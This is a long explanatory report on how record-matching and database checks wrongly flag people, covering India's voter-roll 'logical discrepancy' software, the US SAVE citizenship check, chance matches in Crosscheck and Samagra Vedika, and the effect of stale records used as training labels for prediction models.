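The consequences have grown since the report. Most immigrants' plastic residence permits expired at the end of 2024, and the government replaced them with eVisas, which are online records of immigration status. Employers and landlords now check a status drawn from Home Office data. An immigrant with a correct card could once show it when the database was wrong, but someone who has only an eVisa cannot. The3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, has continued to collect reports of online accounts showing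 another person's details.

### Chance matches in Crosscheck and Samagra Vedika

Even a linking program that applies its rule correctly can join the records of different people if the rule uses too few fields. The Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck, run by Kansas, compared first names, last names and dates of birth on participating states' voter rolls to find people registered in more than one state.

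Two records can agree exactly on name and date of birth and still belong to different people. Suppose 200 men called John Smith were born in 1970. They form 19,900 pairs, and each pair has roughly a one in 365 chance of sharing a birthday, so about 55 pairs will agree exactly by coincidence. A national electorate contains many common names and birth years, so it will contain many more of these coincidental matches.

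*One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith, Morse and colleagues, 2020) estimates that about one voter in 4,000 voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. The researchers counted the pairs of votes with the same name and birth date, then subtracted the number expected by chance. An audit suggested that the true rate could be lower, because some electronic records wrongly show that a person voted. For states that shared parts of Social Security numbers, the researchers could test the matches directly. They calculated that one strategy suggested to states, removing the older of two registrations with the same name and birth date, could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented.

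Some of the pairs belonged to the same person, since people who move often leave an old registration behind, and deleting an unused registration harms nobody. The serious harm came from acting on the match alone, without using the additional digits or confirming that the person had moved. Kansas agreed to suspend Crosscheck in 2019 in a settlement over its security.

The southern Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to decide who is too well off for welfare. The system builds a profile of each household by linking government records on matters such as vehicles, property and pensions. *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (Al Jazeera, 2024) describes Bismillah Bee, a widow who lost her subsidised food after the system linked her late husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. After the Supreme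 Court ordered a review of cancelled ration cards in the state, officials found that about 7.5 per cent of the applicants whose cases they had processed were eligible. This figure covers only people who reapplied, so the rate among everyone who lost a card may differ. Some eligible applicants may also have lost their cards for reasons other than linking errors.

### How India compared its voters with a twenty-year-old roll

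India has carried out the largest recent test of linking identity records. The Election Commission of India, which maintains the voter rolls, began a "special intensive revision" in the state of Bihar in June 2025 and extended it to 12 more states and territories that October. Voters who could trace themselves or a relative to the rolls from the last such revision, carried out from 2002 to 2004, did not need to submit documents. The Commission called this tracing "mapping".

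A booth-level officer, the local official responsible for one polling area, visited each home with a form and helped the voter find an entry on the old roll. When the entry was a relative's, it was usually a parent's or grandparent's. The officer then typed the details into an app. Meanwhile, the Commission had the old paper rolls digitised, and its software compared the old entry with the details on the form.

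In West Bengal, most of the old rolls were in Bengali. According to The Reporters' Collective, computers converted them into English before the comparison. A name could therefore change when the scanner read it, the program transliterated it or the officer typed the new form, even if the family had never changed the spelling.

Software that reads each character correctly 98 per cent of the time gets a 12-character name completely right only about 78 per cent of the time, if the mistakes are independent. At 95 per cent per character, this falls to about 54 per cent. A senior state election official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody had tested the quality of the digitisation, and that it could have been 95 per cent accurate or 60 per cent.

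Missed matches were the first problem to appear. About 3.2 million voters in West Bengal were "unmapped", meaning that the Commission had found neither them nor a relative on the old roll. On 29 December 2025 the state election office admitted in an internal letter that there had been "sporadic errors in conversion of the 2002 electoral rolls into CSV", a common format for data tables. The office allowed officials to excuse unmapped voters from a hearing if a manual search found them on the paper copy. This was a sensible correction, and officials could make it because the paper roll still existed.

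The Commission also used the software to check successfully mapped voters for what it called "logical discrepancies". This check produced far more flags than the first.

### The rules and the Commission's reasons

The Supreme Court of India's order in *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India & Ors* (2026) lists the discrepancies, including mismatches in the father's name or parents' ages, an age gap of more than 50 years with a parent or less than 40 years with a grandparent, and "more than six progeny", which means that more than six voters had named the same person as their ancestor on the old roll.

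Other accounts give different limits. The Reporters' Collective's *Voter registration in WB as it deemed fit* (2026) describes a permitted age gap of 15 to 45 years between voter and parent, and also a test of whether the voter's recorded gender fits their name. Officials in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh told The Reporters' Collective that the range was 18 to 45 years for parents and the minimum was 50 for grandparents. The limits may have varied by state or changed during the work, as the software did. A voter whose father was 47 when the voter was born would pass under the court's version but fail under the other two.

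The Commission had a serious reason to check the links. Voters with a link to the old roll did not have to produce documents, so anyone who wanted to register dishonestly had an incentive to claim a stranger as a parent. Some links were plainly impossible, and an election office has a duty to catch them. The Commission told the court that seven people on the old roll each appeared as the parent of more than 100 voters, according to ThePrint's *6 kids too many?* (2026). *Bengal Voter Roll Scandal* reports that officials also cited a 64-year-old listed as the father of men aged 60 and 59.

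In its affidavit, the Commission defended the individual limits as grounds for suspicion. It conceded that an age gap of less than 15 years between parent and child was possible, but pointed to the legal marriage ages of 18 for women and 21 for men. For large age gaps, it cited survey evidence that women's fertility becomes negligible after 45. It said a flag "merely leads to issuance of notice for the purpose of verification", after which the voter could explain the discrepancy or produce documents.

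The fertility argument supports a limit for mothers, but many voters traced their link through their fathers, and men can have children later in life than women. On marriage ages, Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked during a hearing whether India was a country "where there is no child marriage". A 14-year gap is unusual, but in some districts it is the true gap between many mothers and their eldest children.

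The threshold of six has a similar weakness. The Commission counted 206,056 people with more than six linked children, but only 8,682 of them had more than ten. The rest, about 96 per cent, had between seven and ten, which was an ordinary family size for many Indians born in the first half of the twentieth century. A limit of ten would also have caught the impossible cases, and would have required checks on the families of far fewer people.

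The software also flagged any voter who failed even one test. If a genuine link passed each of five tests 95 per cent of the time, and failures were independent, about 23 per cent of genuine voters would fail at least one. A Fellegi-Sunter score would weigh a misspelt surname against an exact match on first name, village and age, and would let most of those people through. Under the Commission's rules, a single wrong digit could trigger a flag. If a program mistakes the Bengali numeral 4 for the Western numeral 8, which it resembles, a father who was 45 in 2002 becomes 85, and the age gap between him and his child grows from 25 years to 65. The Wire attributes a notice sent to the Nobel laureate Amartya Sen to confusion over this numeral, which apparently made his mother look less than 15 years older than him.

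### How many voters the software flagged

By mid-December 2025 the software had flagged 13.1 million voters in West Bengal and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh, in central India. These were 17 per cent and 41 per cent of the two states' voters, according to internal lists obtained by The Reporters' Collective. In Uttar Pradesh, officials reported 22.2 million entries with logical inconsistencies, according to ThePrint (2026), and in Tamil Nadu, in the south, 11.6 million voters received notices.

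The West Bengal total kept changing. It had reportedly fallen to 9.5 million by 2 January, with no published explanation, but on 19 January the Supreme Court of India gave a figure of about 13.6 million. Officials told reporters that the Commission had repeatedly adjusted the software and added new filters.

In The Wire's breakdown of 13.4 million flagged voters, most (8.5 million) were flagged for a mismatch in the father's name. Almost 2.4 million were flagged for more than six children, 1.3 million for gender, 1.1 million for a parent less than 15 years older and 1.9 million for other age anomalies. These figures add up to more than the total, so some voters must have been flagged for more than one reason.

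Many of the name mismatches were variants that any local clerk would recognise. Krishnan's *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?* recounts how a member of parliament told the Supreme Court that his son had come under scrutiny over the variants Banerjee and Bandopadhyay. Political scientist Partha Chatterjee's article in The Wire, *In West Bengal SIR, logical discrepancy became the Election Commission's alibi* (2026), describes a woman whose married name, Sen, differed from the name Dasgupta on her school certificate. A lawyer for the challengers estimated that about 7 million of the flags were for minor variations in names or spelling, according to LiveLaw's *Mamata Banerjee To Argue Plea Against WB SIR* (2026). He had an interest in a high number, but his estimate is consistent with the 8.5 million mismatches in fathers' names.

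Flags were unevenly distributed, as would be expected if m differed between groups. A rule that flags every disagreement will flag 10 per cent of genuine voters in a group whose names agree in 90 per cent of true matches (an m of 0.9), and 40 per cent in a group with an m of 0.6. The Wire found that mismatches in fathers' names were concentrated in two areas, one with many Gorkha and tribal residents and one with a Muslim majority. Across districts, the share of Muslims correlated at 0.80 with the share of voters flagged for more than six progeny, and the share of people from Scheduled Tribes, India's officially recognised indigenous groups, correlated at 0.64 with flags for very young parents.

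District correlations cannot show which individuals the software flagged. The Sabar Institute, a research group, provides more direct evidence from five polling booths in Kolkata. In one booth, Muslims made up about 30 per cent of the unmapped voters but 72 per cent of those flagged for logical discrepancies, and the other four showed a similar pattern. Five booths are a small sample, and none of this proves that anyone designed the rules to single out Muslims. Transliteration and family size alone can produce a large gap.

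The Commission had reason to expect that some flags would be wrong. It already had software that looked for duplicate voters by comparing personal details and photographs, and in November 2025 it told the Supreme Court that many of the suspected duplicates were not duplicates. According to The Reporters' Collective, the Commission switched that software back on eight days later.

### How many flagged voters were genuine

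No published study has established who was eligible in a random sample of the flagged voters. The outcomes in the two states give only rough limits on how many were eligible.

In West Bengal, local officials cleared many cases, and judicial officers took over about 6 million that remained in dispute. They kept about 3.27 million people on the roll and removed 2.72 million, according to ThePrint. Roughly one in five flagged voters was therefore removed. International IDEA's *Electoral roll revision restricts voter participation in West Bengal polls* (2026) describes a total loss of about 9.1 million names in the state, but most of those people had been listed as dead, absent or registered twice.

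Removal did not prove that a voter was ineligible. Judicial officers worked under a tight deadline before the April 2026 election, and Chatterjee reports Justice Bagchi's remark that getting 70 per cent of the cases right would be a good achievement in the circumstances. At that rate, about 1.8 million of the 6 million decisions would have been wrong, either removing eligible voters or keeping ineligible ones. By 7 August, tribunals had decided 82,782 appeals, and 91 per cent ended with the voter on the roll, according to Bar and Bench's *West Bengal SIR* (2026). But The Wire's *West Bengal SIR tribunals were meant for voter restoration* (2026) points out that this count includes failed challenges to voters already on the roll as well as successful appeals by people who had been removed. The 91 per cent is therefore not a rate of wrongful removal, and the cases decided first may not be typical.

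The evidence from Madhya Pradesh is less direct but clearer. The draft roll of December 2025 had 53.1 million names, according to The Week's *Draft electoral rolls out in MP* (2025). The final roll in February had 54.0 million, an increase of 849,082, according to The Hitavada's *Voters' list finalised* (2026). If officials had removed even half of the 23.5 million flagged voters, they would have needed to add more than 12 million others in two months. So the great majority of the flagged voters almost certainly stayed. Some of them may have been ineligible, since The Reporters' Collective found that officials across the states had abandoned the attempt to check everyone first marked as suspicious. But a flag on two-fifths of the electorate was of little use in deciding who should be removed.

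In August 2026 the Commission said, in reply to a freedom of information request, that it had no definition of "logical discrepancy" and no count of the notices sent, and suggested that the state offices might have them (The News Minute, *ECI has no record of what constitutes 'logical discrepancy' in SIR*). As of late October the Supreme Court had not decided whether the category was lawful (Roy, *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR*). To calculate the share of flags that were wrong, the Commission would need a fixed list of the rules, the number of voters each rule flagged, and the results of a careful check on a random sample of those voters.

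## Running a citizenship check in bulk: the United States SAVE system

SAVE, the US government's online citizenship check, has checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them as possible noncitizens, by the government's count. That is about one in 2,300, compared with two in five for the Indian software in Madhya Pradesh. But a study published in December 2026 found that at least a fifth of the people flagged in four American jurisdictions were citizens. Some citizens are much more likely than others to be wrongly flagged because of the way SAVE searches for records.

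### What changed in May 2025

The federal government set up SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) in 1987 so that benefit offices could check applicants' immigration status, as Friedman and Orey (2026) explain in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*. States have been able to sign agreements to check voters since 2005, but election offices rarely used the system because they had to pay for each query, enter people one at a time and supply an immigration number issued by DHS. A county checking all its voters would have lacked that number for nearly all of them.

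USCIS, which runs SAVE, overhauled it in May 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia identifies three main changes. SAVE now covers citizens by birth; before, it could look up most of them only if they had dealt with DHS for another reason, such as sponsoring an immigrant. It now searches Social Security records, so an official can look up a voter by Social Security number. It also accepts a file listing many people at once.

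USCIS dropped the fee for state and local offices too. At first, these offices needed all nine digits of a voter's Social Security number, according to NPR's *33 million voters have been run through a Trump administration citizenship check*. USCIS later accepted the last four digits, which are often all an election office has.

Use of SAVE grew quickly. State voting agencies had submitted more than 46 million queries by October 2025, and a year later 101 election offices in 29 states had agreements to use it for voter registration. The Department of Justice says SAVE receives more than a million requests a day, including those from benefit agencies. A court shut off the new features for most states in June 2026, and the Supreme Court let those states resume using them on 25 September.

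### One voter's path through the system

A Texas voter named Nel moved from South Africa with his parents when he was eight. He became a citizen at 16 through his parents, when they became citizens, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reports that he had a passport and had been voting for almost ten years when he received a notice questioning his citizenship. A voter with his history could fail the check at several points.

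To start a bulk check, an election official fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's first name, last name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number, along with the reason for the check. The official can add a DHS number, such as the alien registration number (A-number) that immigrants receive, but election offices rarely have one. A citizen's check can go wrong at this stage if the voter roll has a mistyped digit or no Social Security number.

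SAVE then sends the details to the Social Security Administration, which searches the Numident and reports whether the number, the name and the birth date each match. A surname changed at marriage may fail to match. If SAVE cannot find the right record, it prompts the election office to resubmit with more information or the full number.

When the details match, Social Security returns a citizenship code. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia lists the codes, and the last column of the table below gives examples of how a citizen could have each one.

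| Code | Meaning | How a citizen could have it |
|---|---|---|
| A | US citizen | The file is up to date |
| B | Legal alien, eligible to work | Got a number as a permanent resident and later naturalised |
| C | Legal alien, not eligible to work | Came as a temporary worker's child and later naturalised |
| D | Other | Had an unusual status when the number was issued |
| E | Alien student, restricted work authorised | Came to study and later naturalised |
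| F | Conditionally legalised alien | Gained legal status under an amnesty and later naturalised |
| Blank | No citizenship code | Got a number before the agency consistently kept this information |

If Nel's parents got him a Social Security number soon after they arrived, his file probably had code B or C, and their naturalisation would not have changed the code.

Blank codes could have caused far more trouble, since tens of millions of older Americans born in the United States have had one. But Social Security also sends SAVE a place of birth and an indicator for people born abroad, so the system can identify which people with blank codes were born in the United States. SAVE flagged only 28,635 of 65 million voters, so it evidently does not treat everyone with a blank code as a possible noncitizen. There may also be fewer blank codes now. According to Newsroom America, the Social Security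 Administration said in October 2026 that it had updated about 25 million records that lacked citizenship information. Filling in blanks does not help people like Nel, whose file may contain an outdated code.

If SAVE finds code A, it stops searching and reports that the voter is a citizen. It therefore checks noncitizen codes further but accepts citizen codes without another check, including wrong ones like those the 2006 audit found.

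For any of the noncitizen codes, SAVE automatically searches 16 more federal systems if it has a DHS number for the voter, either from the election office or from the Social Security file. If those systems do not confirm citizenship, an analyst takes over and can search other DHS records, including paper files. If SAVE has no DHS number, it stops the automated search and sends the election office a request for one. As of December 2025, SAVE could not search DHS files without an A-number, which Social Security often does not have, according to the Campaign Legal Center.

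This is probably the design's most damaging feature. The naturalised citizens who most need someone to look at their immigration file are those whose Social Security record is out of date, and for some of them nobody does, because the same record lacks a number. Nel's passport should have confirmed his citizenship, since the overhaul also gave SAVE access to State Department databases. Either SAVE did not search those databases for his passport record or the search failed to find it.

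Manual review can fail too. USCIS told The Washington Times that its analysts' most common mistakes involve people born abroad who were citizens at birth but never obtained an official record of citizenship, and people like Nel, whose immigration files may still show a green card (the permit for permanent residents).

SAVE's final reply may be that the voter is a citizen, is dead or has some other status, or that the office needs to send more information. Under the standard agreement between USCIS and the states, an election office is to contact the voter for proof if SAVE returns anything other than citizenship. A mistaken death entry can therefore cause trouble even for a citizen whose code is correct.

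One of SAVE's possible replies is "Lawful Permanent Resident". Nobody can be both a permanent resident and a citizen, so that reply is hard to reconcile with the Department of Justice's claim that SAVE never labels anyone a noncitizen.

An office that gets an inconclusive reply from SAVE is supposed to follow it up with additional verification. But a 2017 federal audit, cited in a brief by the Texas Civil Rights Project (2026), found that most agencies SAVE had prompted to do this between 2012 and 2016 did not complete the extra steps. Those agencies were handling individual benefit claims, and an election office with thousands of inconclusive replies has much more to follow up.

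### What the checks have found

The 28,635 flags are 0.044 per cent of 65 million voters. Results vary considerably between states and counties, partly because some report everyone SAVE flagged and others only those still flagged after a review.

| Place | Voters checked | Result | What further checks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 states, federal count | More than 65 million | 28,635 flagged | No national follow-up |
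| Texas | 18 million | 2,724 flagged | At least 87 citizens in 29 counties |
| Travis County, Texas | Part of the state check | 97 flagged | About a quarter had already shown proof of citizenship |
| Boone County, Missouri | Part of the state check | 74 flagged | More than half were citizens |
| Utah | More than 2 million | 27 noncitizens, 25 likely noncitizens | Figures are the result of the state's own audit |

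Texas flagged 2,724 voters, about 0.015 per cent of its total and a third of the national rate. County officials checking the cases soon found that hundreds of them had registered through the state's Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences. The Texas Tribune (2025) notes that the department requires proof of citizenship from people who register there and keeps a copy. The state could have searched those copies before it sent the names to the counties.

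The figure of 87 wrongly flagged Texans comes from a later investigation by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica. It is a minimum, because the journalists identified cases in only 29 of Texas's 254 counties. In September 2026 the Texas secretary of state announced the results of the statewide review. Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026) treats the announcement as an admission of how error-prone the effort had been. Raw Story is a partisan outlet, but the counties' findings also suggest that the effort was error-prone.

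Boone County's results were worse than Texas's as a whole, though 74 people are too few to draw many conclusions about SAVE in general. The county has a large university, and places that attract students and researchers from abroad probably have more naturalised citizens with out-of-date Social Security codes. A county where nearly everyone was born in the United States could have no wrong flags.

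The federal totals are not all comparable either. In January 2026 a USCIS spokesman said the agency had checked 49.5 million registrations and referred about 10,000 cases to investigators. If the later figure of 28,635 measured the same thing, the most recent 15.5 million checks would have produced 18,635 new cases, six times the earlier rate. More likely, USCIS refers only some of the people it flags.

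DHS also claimed to have found more than 250,000 noncitizens on the voter rolls of four states through a separate comparison with federal files. That is almost nine times as many as SAVE had flagged in 26 states. The department later conceded that its numbers were too high, according to OPB's *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* (2026).

In Georgia, which has about 8 million registered voters, DHS claimed to have found about 2,500 noncitizen voters. The secretary of state's office replied that most had only applied to register and were waiting for the state to investigate their citizenship. Only about 150 had ever voted (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Most noncitizen voters DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all*, 2026). A later state review, using SAVE and a state audit, found about 430 potential noncitizens who had voted at some point in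 the past three decades (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *The hunt for noncitizen Georgia voters yields few results*, 2026).

### What the 98 per cent accuracy figure measures

Supporters and critics could easily misread the 98 per cent figure, which USCIS reported to Congress along with a target lowered from 99 to 97 per cent. The figure does not show that only 2 per cent of flags are wrong, as a supporter might conclude. Nor does the fall from 99 to 98 per cent mean that an extra one per cent of all names checked were wrongly flagged. States had run some 60 million names through the system, and one per cent of that is 600,000, about 21 times the number of people SAVE has flagged in total. A critic quoted by The Washington Times had cited the 60 million names in arguing that the fall meant "an awful lot" of wrongly flagged names.

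Both readings are mistaken because the figure covers only manual reviews. It leaves out the tens of millions of voters whom SAVE confirms automatically, as well as voters whose search stops for lack of a DHS number. The Fair Elections Center points out that searches made with only a Social Security number skip the manual step.

Even among the cases that analysts check, a large share of flags can be wrong when accuracy is 98 per cent. Suppose analysts review 1,000 people, of whom 930 are citizens and 70 are not. They correctly identify all the noncitizens and 910 of the citizens, but fail to confirm the other 20. They are right in 980 of the 1,000 cases, or 98 per cent. But the 90 people left unconfirmed, and therefore flagged, include 20 citizens, so 22 per cent of the flags are wrong.

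### What share of the flags are wrong

The best available estimate comes from a report published on 7 December 2026 by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a research organisation in Washington. Its researchers Jack Friedman and Wren Orey began the study because, they said, little was known about how accurate SAVE was or how much work it created for election officials. Of the people SAVE had flagged, 22 per cent turned out to be citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026).

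The detailed data came from four jurisdictions. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, reports that SAVE had mistakenly flagged hundreds of Americans. If all of them were in those four jurisdictions, the researchers had data on roughly 900 to 4,500 flagged people. That is enough for a reasonably precise estimate of what happened there, but they may not represent the country.

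Nissenbaum also writes that SAVE "misidentified at least one in five American voters as noncitizens". The one in five refers only to flagged voters. Taken literally, the quotation would mean 13 million wrong flags among 65 million voters.

If the 22 per cent holds for the whole national count, about 6,300 of the 28,635 people flagged were citizens. Nearly all of the 65 million voters checked were citizens, so the false positive rate would be about 6,300 divided by 65 million. This is just under 0.01 per cent, or about one wrong flag for every 10,000 citizens checked.

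This is valid only if the two counts cover comparable voters and define a flag the same way, and either condition may not hold. The four jurisdictions may have more or fewer naturalised citizens than the 26 states. Their officials may also have removed obvious mistakes before counting, which would make 22 per cent too low for the raw flags. But offices with detailed data may be the ones that had noticed a problem and looked into it, which would make the figure too high.

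The low false positive rate is a much safer finding than the 22 per cent, because it would stay low whatever share of the flags were wrong. If 10 per cent were wrong, SAVE would have wrongly flagged one citizen in about 23,000. At 50 per cent, close to Boone County's result, the rate would be one in about 4,500. Even if every flag were wrong, the rate could not exceed one in about 2,300, because there are only 28,635 flags.

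The other 78 per cent also include some citizens. A person counts as a wrongly flagged citizen only once somebody finds proof of citizenship, and some citizens never receive the letter, ignore it or cannot find their documents. The result is therefore better read as "at least one in five".

The official count of 28,635 probably also leaves out many people whose citizenship SAVE could not confirm. Medicaid offices have used Social Security data to check citizenship for about 15 years, and soon after they began, states reported successful matches for 93 to 99 per cent of applicants, according to the Institute for Responsive Government. If SAVE failed to match 1 per cent of 65 million voters, 650,000 people would have received an inconclusive result, far more than the official count. Whether they count as flagged depends on what their election office does next. Under the standard agreement,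 the office should ask them for proof if it cannot resolve the case itself.

### Why both sides can cite true figures

SAVE found only about 22,000 possible noncitizens among 65 million voters. Because it flags so few people, wrongly flagging only about 0.01 per cent of the citizens it checks can mean that at least one in five of the people it flags is a citizen. Supporters of SAVE can point to the low error rate among citizens, and opponents to the large share of citizens among those flagged.

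The figures are useful for different decisions. A legislator deciding whether to check a whole roll can use the false positive rate to estimate roughly how many citizens the check would wrongly flag. A county clerk with a list of 100 flagged voters needs to know how many are likely to be citizens. By the Bipartisan Policy Center's estimate, about 22 are, so the clerk has strong grounds to investigate the list but none to cancel every registration on it. The centre similarly found that SAVE "performs poorly" as the sole judge of citizenship but has value as an initial screen.

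The risk also varies widely among citizens around the average of one in 10,000. Someone born in Ohio with a matching name is very unlikely to get a noncitizen code. Nearly all wrong flags probably fall on people born abroad. Naturalised citizens are about a tenth of eligible American voters, so if they account for almost all of the 6,300, their risk is closer to one in 1,000.

The risk also varies among naturalised citizens. Someone who has updated her Social Security record should pass within seconds. If her record still has an old noncitizen code and there is no DHS number in the file, she will fail every time an election office runs the check, unless somebody corrects the record or keeps a note of the earlier result.

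A wrong flag can also have consequences beyond the voter roll. According to The Texas Tribune, a USCIS official told a conference that people SAVE flags as noncitizens are also referred to DHS for possible criminal investigation, because falsely claiming citizenship to register to vote is a crime. Singh (2026) writes in *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program* that misusing the results can damage trust in elections. Officials who present the raw number of flags as the number of noncitizen voters may later have to withdraw the figure, as DHS did.

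### The government's case for SAVE

The government's strongest argument is that the old system was worse for checking voters' citizenship. States usually had to rely on other evidence, such as old driving licence records, which also go out of date when people naturalise. Social Security data have faults, but they let a state confirm most voters' citizenship without asking them for anything.

Phil McGrane, Idaho's Republican secretary of state, told NPR that he wanted to check eligibility while making things "easier for voters". Medicaid offers some evidence that a database check can do this. In 2009, Congress let states check Social Security data instead of demanding citizenship documents from every applicant, and one state expected to save up to $26 million a year in administrative costs. The check replaced paperwork for the great majority of applicants, whose data matched. SAVE also spares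 voters paperwork where a state would otherwise demand documents, but it adds a burden where the state previously accepted a sworn statement of citizenship.

The checks do find noncitizens. Utah's audit identified 27, and Lucas (2026), in *7 States Uncovered Noncitizen Voter Registrations as SAVE Act Debate Heightens*, reports that at least seven states had found some on their rolls in the first half of 2026. According to PolitiFact, Florida's election crimes office investigated more than 835 people using SAVE, driving licence records and other documents, and judged 198 of them likely noncitizens who had illegally registered or voted. That is a very small share of Florida's more than 13.3 million registered voters, but each case could involve an unlawful vote.

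Officials sometimes register noncitizens by mistake. New Jersey disclosed that an error involving its Motor Vehicle Commission had registered 6,600 noncitizens, fewer than 400 of whom had voted, according to News From The States. Many of these people may not have known they were registered. A bulk check could catch such a mistake before anyone voted and risked prosecution. Catching these mistakes is probably a better reason to use SAVE than finding deliberate fraud, because one faulty form or program can add thousands of ineligible people at once.

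A state can use SAVE without treating a flag as proof of noncitizenship. It can run the check, look for evidence of citizenship in its own files and contact only the voters whose cases remain unresolved. This would preserve most of the benefit of SAVE but take some staff time. With 2,724 flags in a state of 18 million voters, the extra work should be manageable.

### From checking voters to listing citizens

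The March 2026 executive order goes further than SAVE by requiring federal agencies to compile state lists of adult citizens from their own files. With SAVE, an election office starts with its own voter roll and asks about each person on it.

Such lists have reasonable uses. A state could use one to confirm many voters' citizenship at once without uploading their details to a federal system. It could also use the list to find unregistered citizens and invite them to register. If officials never treated a missing name as evidence against anyone, gaps in the list would do little harm.

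The danger is treating the list as complete. The United States has about 240 million adult citizens, so a list that included 99 per cent of them would still omit about 2.4 million. They would come disproportionately from groups that SAVE already has trouble confirming, such as naturalised citizens with old codes and people who acquired citizenship through a parent.

An election official would also learn less from a missing name than from a failed SAVE search. SAVE's reply at least indicates whether the system could not find a Social Security record or needs an immigration number. A voter could be missing from a list because of an old citizenship code, a mistaken death entry or a move from another state, and the official would have no way to tell which.

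Making a list for each state from federal files requires current addresses, which SAVE does not need because a state asking about a voter already has one. The Numident was not designed to keep addresses current, and millions of Americans move between states every year. A woman born in Ohio, with a correct citizenship record, could move to Arizona in June, register there in August and be missing from Arizona's list in November because her address in the federal files is still in Ohio.

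Each state would then have to match the list to its voter roll. If the list came without Social Security numbers, the state would have to rely on names, birth dates and addresses, and any changed surname or differently spelled first name could make a citizen who is on the list seem to be missing from it.

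## Training a model on records that contain errors

When a SAVE lookup returns a wrong result because a record is outdated, the error affects only the person the record belongs to. If an agency trained a model on such records to predict which voters are noncitizens, the model could also misclassify people whose own records are accurate.

### What the model learns

Suppose a data set covers 1,000 foreign-born voters, of whom 990 are citizens and 10 are not. If a fifth of the citizens have stale records that still list them as noncitizens, the data contain 198 wrong "noncitizen" labels and 10 correct ones. About 95 per cent of the "noncitizen" labels are therefore wrong.

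A model given only the information that these voters are foreign-born will assign each of them a 20.8 per cent risk of being a noncitizen, when the true risk is 1 per cent. The model's arithmetic is correct, but it predicts how often the file lists such voters as noncitizens rather than how often they are noncitizens.

The usual test will not reveal the problem. Developers hold back part of the data and check whether the predicted risks match the outcomes there (calibration). But about 208 in every 1,000 of the held-back voters will also be labelled "noncitizen", so the model will look almost perfectly calibrated. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites research suggesting that roughly 5 per cent of labels in real datasets are wrong, and warns that testing against such labels can substantially overstate a model's accuracy. To find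 the error here, somebody would have to check a sample of the voters against their documents.

Giving the model more detail can make matters worse. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 voters are retired citizens, whose records are often stale because no new employer has checked their status for years. The other 500 work, and all 10 noncitizens are among them.

| Group | Citizens | Noncitizens | Stale records | Risk the model learns | True risk |
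|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | 500 | 0 | 150 | 30% | 0% |
| Working | 490 | 10 | 48 | 11.6% | 2% |

The model now wrongly ranks the pensioners above the noncitizens, so an agency that started with the highest-scoring cases would investigate 500 pensioners before any noncitizens.

Health researchers have measured a milder version of this effect. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares models trained on diagnoses in patients' records with models trained on laboratory measurements. When the highest-scoring tenth of participants were tested, the models trained on recorded diagnoses found 26 per cent fewer people with diabetes, 23 per cent fewer with poor kidney function and 29 per cent fewer with anaemia. The gap for anaemia grew to 48 per cent under a stricter threshold.

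Still, finding each case took 15 tests with the model trained on recorded anaemia, compared with 33 with random testing and 11 with the model trained on measurements. A model trained on faulty labels can therefore be useful. Faulty labels are probably a bigger problem for citizenship, because noncitizens are so rare among registered voters that outdated records can easily outnumber them.

### Why more data cures some errors and not others

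Let p be the true share of noncitizens among people with certain features, such as a given age and birthplace. Let a be the chance that a citizen has a wrong "noncitizen" label, and b the chance that a noncitizen has a wrong "citizen" label. The share of these people with a "noncitizen" label is then

r = a(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = a + (1 − a − b)p.

If a and b are the same for everyone, the noise is random with respect to people's features. The model's estimated risk r will be wrong, but it still rises with the true risk p as long as a and b add up to less than 1, so the model still ranks people in the right order. In a small dataset, one group may have more wrong labels than another by chance, and collecting more data evens this out. Someone who knows a and b can also recover the true risk, since p = (r − a)/(1 − a − b). In the example, that gives (0.208 − 0.2)/0.8, or 1 per cent.

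Problems arise when *a* varies with people's features. It is 30 per cent for the retired voters and about 10 per cent for the working ones, which outweighs the small difference in *p*. With a million such voters instead of 1,000, the model would learn the same wrong risks more precisely.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee an error below a floor proportional to the average noise rate. In the worst case, ordinary training already does about as well as any method can, so a better algorithm alone will not solve the problem.

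Wrong labels do the most harm when they cluster far from the true boundary between the classes, among cases that should be easy to classify, according to *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022). They can then reduce accuracy considerably, even at noise levels that would hardly matter if the errors were spread evenly. A woman who naturalised in 1985 and has since retired should be an easy case, because almost everyone like her on the voter roll is a citizen, but her record is also among the most likely to be out of date.

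*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the ranking of risks stays the same under a broad range of feature-dependent noise. That might be enough for an agency that only wants to decide which cases to open first. But the agency would need to show that its own errors fall within that range, and the stale records in the table do not.

### Blank fields and investigations that create labels

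A model can also learn from missing information, because many programs treat a blank as a separate value. Since most blank citizenship fields in Social Security data have belonged to people born in the United States, a model might learn to treat a blank as a sign of citizenship. But the Social Security Administration has recently filled in many of these fields. The people whose fields are still blank may be a very different group, and a model trained before the update would still treat a blank as a sign of citizenship.

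A separate problem, feedback, arises when a model's scores decide whom an agency investigates and the findings become labels for the next version. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 benefit claims in each of two districts contain an error. Investigators randomly check 300 claims in the northern district, finding 30 errors, and 100 in the southern district, finding 10. If the agency labels every unchecked claim "correct", the error rate appears to be 3 per cent in the north and 1 per cent in the south.

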